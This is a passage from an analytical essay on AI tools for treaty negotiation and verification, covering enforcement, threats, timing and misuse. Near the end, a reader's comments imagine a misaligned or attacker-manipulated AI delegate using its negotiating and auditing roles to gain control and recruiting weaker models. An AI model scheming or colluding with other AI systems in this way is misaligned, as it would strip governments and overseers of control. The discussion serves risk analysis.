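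The reader also pointed out that compliance often depends on interpretation. If a treaty bans "training a more capable model", a camera can't settle whether fine-tuning an existing model or combining several small ones breaks it. Cotton-Barratt replied that a smart system can infer a lot from what it observes, but that the main purpose was to widen the range of things states can make agreements about, not to settle cases like these. That limit is reasonable, and it means negotiators should write rules about things an auditor can count, such as chips or the size of training runs. But a state could then obey such a rule and still find another way to build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

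### From detecting a breach to punishing it

An inspector can report that a state has cheated, but other states still have to punish it. In the earlier example, suppose that they punish only a fraction *s* of detected violations and that a state keeps its gain of 10 if it goes unpunished. Cheating then leaves a state worse off on average only if *p* × *s*, the chance that a violation is both detected and punished, exceeds 25 percent. If other states punish only one in five detected violations, even perfect detection won't deter cheating.

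Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't say how an AI system would enforce a treaty, but Forethought's later design for AI arbitration includes a mild form of enforcement. The parties put money in escrow, and the system releases it or imposes a penalty depending on how it rules. Two states could each deposit a sum with a third country, for example. This would make punishment more certain, but a state that expects a decisive lead in AI might be willing to lose its deposit.

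A stronger method would act on the computing power itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, cites a design for licensing AI chips through their firmware, the basic software built into them. If chips needed regular licence renewals to keep running, an enforcer could shut down a violator's chips by withholding the renewals. This comes closer to solving Fearon's commitment problem, because the penalty would limit the violator's growing strength. But a false alarm would be much more serious, and whoever controlled the licences could also use them as a weapon.

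A reader of the 2025 paper suggested using very accurate AI lie detection, mainly to help the United States and China make credible commitments in talks about superintelligence. Lie detection would help more with private information than with commitment. A mediator that could confirm an official's answers would escape some of the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, but an official who sincerely promises restraint today may change course next year or lose office. A government could also get around the test by sending an envoy who knew nothing about a secret programme.

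### Threats and premature lock-in

Devices that make promises credible can also make threats credible, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear a race to extort. For more on the downsides, they point to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, which argues that advances in the skills agents need to cooperate can also make them better at coercion.

Suppose a state demands 20 from a rival and threatens a cyberattack in which the rival would lose 40 and the attacker 5. The rival can normally refuse without being attacked, because the first state would only lose 5 by attacking after a refusal. If the first state hands the decision to an AI system that nobody can recall, the threat becomes credible, and the rival does better to give up 20 than to lose 40.

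The rival's best defence is to bind itself first, with a system that will never pay, and to make sure the other state knows. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, the attack goes ahead even though neither wanted it. The first state would still take that risk if it thought the chance that its rival had already committed was below 80 percent.

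One safeguard would be to build commitment devices that work only when every affected party has agreed to them. This would allow treaties and normally block extortion threats. But engineers who can build such devices can probably also build ones that don't require consent, and a weak state might sign under pressure.

The authors' other worry, premature lock-in, could arise even without threats. Suppose an AI system enforces a permanent limit on the size of training runs. Better algorithms might later make much smaller runs dangerous, or safety research might make larger ones harmless, but the system would still enforce the old limit. Letting the parties change the rule by unanimous consent would allow them to fix many such mistakes while still preventing any one party from backing out alone. This wouldn't help if one party benefited from a mistake and vetoed the change, or if the people harmed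 by the mistake had no say in the treaty.

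## Why build these tools early, and could that backfire?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to supply most valuable AI applications soon after they become feasible. They still favor starting now because AI is improving so quickly that a delay of a few months could leave people without a tool when they need it. The general strategy, differential acceleration, is to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it.

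### Why speed up applications?

Vaintrob sorts the ways to steer AI development into four quadrants. People can speed up or slow down either applications or paradigms (the underlying ways of building AI). She and Cotton-Barratt focus on speeding up applications.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think safer paradigms may also deserve more attention. Their example is preferring agents assembled from language models, which are fairly easy to inspect, to agents trained end to end. Later systems build on whichever paradigm becomes dominant, so the effects could outlast any single tool. But the dominant paradigms often come from well-funded companies, which makes promoting a rival expensive, and success might speed up AI as a whole more than a new application would.

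Forethought also sees a place for slowing down dangerous applications, but finds this less promising than speeding up useful ones. Many people want the technology and would lose something if it came late, so trying to delay it creates opposition. A delay is also hard to sustain, because when one investor backs away, another may step in. Speeding up a useful tool requires nobody else's agreement, and few people will object.

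Developers can build an AI treaty negotiator without permission, but it is useless until at least two governments agree to negotiate through it, so building early delays the need for consensus but doesn't remove it. People with worse judgment about which tools are safe can also build them without permission.

### What a few months could buy

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 24, and a tool that could verify a ban on it arrives in month 27. The world is exposed for three months. Speeding up the tool by two months would cut this to one month, and speeding it up by four months would put the tool first. But governments would not start using it on the day it was ready, and if they took a year to adopt it, the picture would change:

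| Speed-up | Tool ready | Exposed period with immediate adoption | Exposed period if adoption takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 27 | 3 months | 15 months |
| Two months | Month 25 | 1 month | 13 months |
| Four months | Month 23 | None | 11 months |

Developers would now have to finish the tool 15 months sooner to close the gap. Whether a four-month gain still matters depends on the kind of danger. If every exposed month carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the gain lowers the total risk from 26 percent to 20 percent. That is about the same reduction as with immediate adoption, where the gain lowers the risk from 6 percent to zero. But in some cases, such as Fearon's rising state, the treaty has to come before the capability, because whoever gets the capability first will no longer accept limits. Being 11 months late is then as bad as being 15 months late.

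Nobody knows in advance when the tool or the danger will arrive. Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it. Speeding it up by four months would put it ahead of the danger only if it would otherwise have been less than four months late, a probability of 4/48, or about 8 percent. With stakes this high, 8 percent could easily justify the work, but most speed-ups of this size would not change which comes first.

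Vaintrob argues that each month will matter more as AI progress accelerates. She imagines treaty-negotiating tools that are due for a huge improvement in a month, and thinks getting that improvement a month earlier could make a big difference. But dangerous capabilities might be improving just as fast, and parliaments probably wouldn't ratify treaties any faster.

### Four levers for a treaty negotiator

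Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up the development of an AI application, one of which is better data and benchmarks. To train a treaty negotiator, developers would want records of past talks, ideally including private notes and rejected drafts. Governments hold most of these records. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its authors conceded that people who work on existential risk have no particular advantage in international negotiation. Developers could fill part of the gap with simulated talks between AI systems. If they designed the talks so that they knew every possible deal, they could also measure how much of the available gain an AI negotiator achieved and whether it leaked any secrets.

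Developers can also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it do a particular job. A negotiator might need a record of every party's positions, a routine that searches for packages, and a rule for when to consult officials. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 paper from the research group Epoch, which found that scaffolding, fine-tuning and better prompts could improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The next model may make this work unnecessary, but the work could still be worthwhile if the boost came at a critical time.

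As AI takes over research, progress in each field will depend more on how much computing power decision-makers give it. Advocates could ask AI companies or governments to reserve some computing power for treaty tools before a crisis. The tools may also be expensive to run, and Forethought warns that by default wealthy actors might benefit most.

The remaining option is to remove barriers unrelated to the AI itself. Diplomats would need an interface they could use, secure servers, an operator they trusted and legal authority to negotiate this way. For treaties, removing these barriers looks like the most valuable of the four options. If foreign ministries cut the adoption delay from 12 months to 3 by preparing while developers were still building, the exposed period in the example would fall from 15 months to 6. That nine-month reduction is more than twice what finishing the tool four months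 early would achieve.

### Would the market build them anyway?

A philanthropist who funds a negotiation tool may only replace a company that would have built it anyway, and falling costs may soon make the work trivial to repeat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that both effects reduce what early work can achieve. They answer that the market might take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose to build tools with few paying customers. A successful demonstration could also attract investors.

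New technology could make early work on coordination tools irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought therefore recommends aiming for near-term gains or producing things that stay useful when models change, such as good datasets. This suggests that a small team should be wary of spending most of its time on scaffolding, the software built around a model. Early tools can still have lasting effects by speeding up work on their successors.

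One commenter on the 2025 paper thought closer to 5 percent of the existential risk field should work on AI applications, rather than the paper's 30 percent. The commenter expected companies to build most forecasting and coordination tools by default, since politicians want better predictions and firms want help with mergers. In the commenter's view, most of the value lies in automating AI safety research, where commercial incentives are weaker and the field already has the right training data.

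One of the authors agreed that the tools will eventually have markets, but replied that the point is to get them sooner, even if only slightly. The author added that the commenter's argument would also count against automating safety research, because whoever is winning the race has an obvious interest in automating it.

The commenter is probably right about mergers, and companies already use AI to negotiate with suppliers. But merging companies can rely on courts to enforce the contract, and their tool doesn't have to withstand a hostile intelligence service. Rival governments would need a much more secure product, and there are few such buyers.

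### Could the tools speed up dangerous AI?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think negotiation tools are peripheral to core AI progress. A popular tool might add to hype and attract investment, which would bring powerful AI closer, but it might also draw talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small. Tools that automate research could affect AI progress more. For those, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI came later.

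This covers the pace of AI in general, but a tool can also strengthen a particular dangerous skill. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, considers fact-checking tools much safer to build than ones that use strategic planning or persuasion. A good AI delegate would need both skills, so by this standard it is one of the riskier applications, even if it barely affects the overall pace of AI.

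### Who has taken up the idea?

80,000 Hours, which draws heavily on the 2025 paper, repeats its argument about timing and suggests that getting verification tools a few months earlier could let people settle critical safety commitments before dangerous systems exist. It compares the usual delay in putting a proven technology to use with that of mRNA vaccines, whose technology was proven in the mid-2000s, though COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody could have made a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus appeared.

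Its recommendation is also more modest than Forethought's. It suggests that perhaps only a few hundred more people should work on AI tools for decision-making, because the field is immature, has few jobs and could produce harmful projects. It acknowledges that Forethought is more optimistic and that its own assessment may underrate the work.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks, from July to October 2025, developing tools for coordination and for understanding complex situations. The organisers hoped such tools could "defuse race dynamics". According to a later reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but further fellowships were uncertain.

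Neither case is independent evidence for the argument, because the foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the 2025 paper, two of the 2026 authors helped run the fellowship, and Vaintrob and Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours input on its guide.

### What if governments don't want a deal?

Better tools won't help if the powerful have no interest in an agreement. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), the AI researcher David Dalrymple argues that global coordination around safe AI use is no longer plausible, which, if true, would leave tools for negotiating treaties without users. He thinks the crucial question is now whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and form defensive coalitions.

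In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter supports Forethought's view that useful tools are missing, but employees can't make agreements on behalf of states. In November, however, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, according to Bloomberg.

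Technology can affect political will, though. A government may reject limits because it expects its rivals to cheat, and a reliable inspector could change its mind. But if it rejects limits because it thinks the dangers are exaggerated or expects to gain by racing, there may be no agreement that both sides would accept, and better inspection won't create one. Trump's statement fits either explanation.

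Some of the most useful work may therefore be ordinary persuasion. In an October 2026 piece for Forethought, Avi Parrack argued that the United States is in a strong enough position to pace frontier AI, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. Convincing officials of this might do more to bring about a treaty than a better negotiating tool would.

Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses, even though some of the highest stakes may be in diplomacy. Confidential monitoring may also need a large up-front investment, while its benefits are spread across society, so companies have less reason to pay for it. Forethought looks to philanthropists and governments to fund it.

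Vaintrob returned to adoption several times on the podcast, and she hopes people will want advanced versions once they have seen others use simpler ones. Forethought recommends starting soon, building openly and publishing tests of how well the tools perform. Slow adoption makes it less likely that a few months' head start will reverse the order of events, but it may be the best reason to begin early, because governments need time to trust a system and developers can't make up for a late start by spending more on compute.

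### Collusion, coups and compromised delegates

Confidentiality helps conspirators for the same reason it helps diplomats. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each officer the plotters approach has a 10 percent chance of reporting them. The plotters then have only a 35 percent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of recruiting all ten undetected. A system that asked officers privately and revealed their names only when ten were willing would remove most of this risk. The same system could equally help ten employees who each want to expose a dangerous project but are afraid to speak first.

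Forethought also worries that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. This complicates its case for helping AI companies agree to slow down, because members of a cartel also agree to hold back. The two kinds of agreement differ in who benefits, and a mediator that serves only the companies is unlikely to account for outsiders' interests. Another concern is that automated enforcement could replace the social pressures that now reward good behavior, making people more selfish.

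80,000 Hours guesses that the tools will prevent more harm than they cause, because malicious people are uncommon and most bad decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. Forethought adds that large groups may gain more from the tools, since small cliques already coordinate more easily. But the rarity of malicious people offers only limited protection, because a coup needs only a few people and ordinary greed is enough to motivate price-fixing. 80,000 Hours also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warning that individual steps toward more coordination aren't necessarily beneficial, even though universal coordination would be.

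Unequal access could make this worse. If one government or company has much better negotiation and forecasting tools than everyone else, it can use them to gain power or, in the extreme case, seize control. 80,000 Hours therefore wants the tools to be widely available. That would help weaker parties keep up, but it would also give more conspirators access to the tools.

The AI delegates may be compromised. In an online discussion of the 2026 article, a reader pointed out that AI systems would be negotiating, settling disputes, checking compliance and recording what people want. This would give a misaligned system, or one manipulated by an attacker, a powerful means of control. A co-author replied that manipulation by attackers was the more urgent worry. The co-author thought many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, while effective scheming by the AI itself would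 require significantly more capable models.

Another reader asked whether people would keep using older models for coordination after much more capable ones had arrived. The author thought this plausible. Governments could keep using an older model as a mediator or an auditor, since both sides want it to be trustworthy. They seem less likely to keep one as a delegate, because a government that expects its rival to bring the strongest available negotiator will want to do the same.

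The reader also worried that a capable misaligned system might easily recruit weaker, more obedient ones, and that putting delegates throughout the economy would give it many more to recruit. Using older models would not remove this danger, because the misaligned system could recruit them.

### How "defense-favoured" changes the advice

Forethought answers the misuse objection by narrowing what it wants people to build. It argues that society may need some coordination tools to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely, and could use them to organise against cartels and coups. It also thinks somebody will almost certainly build such tools anyway, so careful people should get involved early enough to influence the designs and spread access. It considers some applications fairly safe already, such as group facilitation that everyone can inspect and, provided everyone can use it, "charter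 tech", its name for tools that look for loopholes and perverse incentives in an institution's rules.

These safer examples differ from the treaty tools. Facilitation is hard to abuse because it is open, whereas the neutral mediator and the confidential auditor are useful because they keep secrets. Developers could limit the danger by restricting who may use a confidential tool or what kinds of agreement it will handle, but someone would have to set and enforce those limits. Forethought says it is "not yet confident" which parts of the field are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. It calls for more research on which versions, if any, are robustly good.

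The belief that somebody will build these tools anyway also changes the case for starting early. In 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt emphasised speed. The 2026 article still favours early work, but puts more weight on which version people build and who gets to use it.

The two aims can conflict because careful design takes time. In the original timeline, finishing the verification tool four months sooner would make it ready in month 23, a month before the danger. If its developers spent three more months checking how people might misuse it, they would release it in month 26, two months too late. Skipping the checks would let them release it in time, but governments might then adopt a system that one of them had learned to manipulate.
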